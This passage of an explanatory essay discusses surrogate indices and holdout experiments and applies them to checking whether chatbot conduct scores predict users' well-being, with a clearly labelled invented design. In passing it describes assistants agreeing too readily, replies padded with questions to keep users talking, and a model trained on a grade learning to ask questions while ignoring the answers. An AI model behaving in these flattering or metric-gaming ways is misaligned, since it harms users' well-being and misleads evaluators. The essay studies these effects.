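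| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Anyone who assumed after six quarters that the early effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%, because the programme's advantage later shrank. The surrogate index was nearly right. It used data from the other three places to estimate how strongly early jobs, earnings and welfare payments predicted work over the nine years.

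The result is impressive, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Athey and colleagues could check these because they had the late results. With six quarters of data, the early measures seemed to capture the programme's effect on employment. Comparability failed, however, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years, by 1.1 percentage points, than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. The prediction still held, but without assuming comparability the data would allow any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points, and without assuming Prentice's condition any effect from −18.6 to 12.4. Athey and colleagues also needed the nine-year results to know that six quarters were enough. They hope researchers will build a public library of indices that have worked, so that later studies of similar programmes won't have to wait.

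No such library exists for chatbots, and surveys of existing users would be a poor way to start one. People with more free time may use an app more both now and next year, so a prediction of later use from early use partly reflects their free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads researchers to overestimate long-term effects. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, which Sigerson and colleagues describe, methods that relied on ordinary user data sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong. The workshop's experts therefore preferred to learn the link between early and late effects from past experiments, though few companies have run enough long ones.

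High agreement between early and late measures can be less useful than it sounds. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), by Sigerson and colleagues, examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Launch decisions based on the surrogate index at two weeks would have matched those made at two months 95% of the time. But only 79% of the changes that looked good on the index still looked good at two months, and the index missed 35% of the changes that looked good at two months. By a rough calculation from these figures, only about one change in ten looked good at two months, so a company that never launched anything would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

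### Keeping some people on the old version

Someone still has to measure late outcomes, and the most direct way is with a *holdout*, a random group that keeps the old version while everyone else gets the new one. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook's testing system sets aside users who see none of the changes under test, so that the company can measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

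Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, go further than a plain holdout. They wanted to know whether showing more ads in Google's search results taught people to ignore them. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the number of clicks reflects both how many ads there are and how willing people are to click. The effect of the number of ads is much larger and varies with the season and other changes to the system, so it can easily hide a change in people's willingness to click.

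The researchers ended the experiment by showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned in the previous months. To avoid waiting until the end, they also showed the new ads for one day to a fresh random group who normally saw the old ones. Comparing this group with people who had seen the new ads for months showed how habits were changing, because both groups saw the same ads that day.

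Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the ads people had seen changed how willing they were to click on ads. Google therefore cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years, which was better for users and for the business. A short experiment might have favoured more ads. But each observation took about three months, so even Google had very few for building a model to predict long-term effects. Clicks are also much easier to measure than well-being, since Google records them automatically, without a survey.

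### Conduct scores still lack this test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to test whether scores for a chatbot's conduct predict its users' well-being months later. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, calls for short-term measures that can predict long-term flourishing, because large long-term datasets are hard to collect.

The closest evidence comes from two trials that varied an assistant's conduct. Kirk and colleagues randomised how warm the assistant was, and Ibrahim and colleagues randomised how readily it agreed. However, they measured effects after only four weeks and three weeks respectively, and neither trial tested whether a general conduct score could predict the results.

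Researchers have become much better at scoring AI conduct. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) graded ten leading models on 809 measures of conduct in 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns each. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, a kappa of 0.67, which is good for this kind of grading.

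But agreement with experts shows only that the scores reflect expert opinion. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that evaluators should ultimately relate these behaviours to what happens to people. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which includes a trial benchmark for teenagers' mental health conversations, also states that its exposure estimates don't measure clinical outcomes.

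### A worked design

The following design is an illustration with invented results, and no developer is known to have run it. It tests four changes to an assistant's conduct at once, with users who ask for relationship advice.

When the developer releases a new version, it randomly assigns volunteers to five groups. One group, the holdout, keeps the old conduct, and each of the other four gets one change. Reviewers grade conversations from each variant against the current standard, reading several consecutive evenings from each user who has agreed to it. All the volunteers answer the same questions about well-being at the start and after one, six and twelve months. Anderson and colleagues suggest two suitable questionnaires, the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

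The graded conversations should come from users who aren't in the survey. By chance, one group may contain more contented people, who could both bring out better replies and report higher well-being. Grading the same people's conversations would then make the score look more predictive than it is. Sigerson and colleagues describe this problem and recommend splitting the sample.

Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations after a year. With an adjustment for well-being at the start, it needs about 4,000 people in each group to answer the last survey. If only 37% stay that long, as in the survey of Character.AI users, it has to recruit about 10,800 per group, or 54,000 in all. That is about half a percent of ten million users. The results might look like this:

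| Change to the assistant | Conduct grade (points out of 100) | Well-being at 1 month | At 6 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the other person's side | +10 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Agrees only when it has grounds to | +8 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Adds a reminder to talk to a friend | +9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ends every reply with a question | 0 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

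All figures are differences from the holdout, with well-being measured in standard deviations. The twelve-month figures have a margin of error of about ±0.035.

The correlation between the conduct grade and well-being at twelve months is 0.88 across the four changes but only 0.16 without the last row, so it gives the standard little support. A developer who chose the reminder for its high grade would not improve well-being. One who relied on the one-month survey would do worse, because the endless questions score highest on it.

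The developer can now revise the standard by keeping the items on asking for the other side and on unearned agreement, removing the one on reminders, and adding one that marks down questions whose only purpose is to keep the user talking. Reviewers can apply the revised standard to the next version within days. However, the developer wrote it to fit these four results, so it has to test the standard on further changes before treating it as validated.

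A developer that replaces its model every six weeks would go through about nine models during the year. It could apply the same five kinds of conduct to each new model, which would be better than freezing all five variants and leaving the volunteers with an ageing assistant. The study would then measure each kind of conduct across several models. The developer could also copy Google and give all five groups the same assistant for a thirteenth month, then survey them again. Any differences that remained between the groups would reflect lasting changes in the users.

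### What would break it

An assistant can affect people in ways that no grade of its replies captures. If the variants differ in such an effect, the holdout will reveal it after a year, as it did for the endless questions. A developer who stopped using holdouts once the standard seemed reliable would miss the next such effect. Effects that all five variants share are a worse problem, because the design can't detect them at all. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with other people, and every variant might reduce that time equally. Detecting this would require a comparison group that doesn't use an assistant, as in the trial that paid people to give up AI.

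The link between conduct and well-being can also weaken once the developer trains models on the grade. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that finds that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and starts sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts later activity as well. Similarly, asking for the sister's side might help Ruth because the assistant uses her answer, but a model trained on the grade could learn to ask the question and ignore what she says.

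Anderson and colleagues propose using follow-up surveys first for evaluation and then, where researchers have validated them, as training signals. But training can undo the validation. A developer could reduce the problem by using the survey scores only to approve releases, but it would still be selecting for versions that score well, so it would need a new holdout whenever it changed how it trains its models.

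Finally, the design keeps some people on a version that the developer may believe is worse. Sigerson and colleagues list withholding a better experience as a drawback of long experiments. The developer's belief can be wrong. In CAST, patients on placebo went without drugs that appeared to work, and they were more likely to survive than patients who took the drugs. Random assignment is easiest to defend when the developer doesn't know which conduct is better, as with many everyday questions about quarrels. It is much harder to defend when the danger is known, so if any replies encourage self-harm, the developer should correct them in every group at once, even if that spoils the comparison.

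Volunteers should also know that their version may differ from other people's, and be able to leave. Asking for consent will make the sample less typical, but the alternative is to experiment on people's relationships without telling them. The developer should decide in advance what result would end the study early, although such a rule may not help much when harms are slow. In the invented results, the variant with the endless questions looked best after one month and was within the margin of error after six, so its users would probably have kept it for the whole year.
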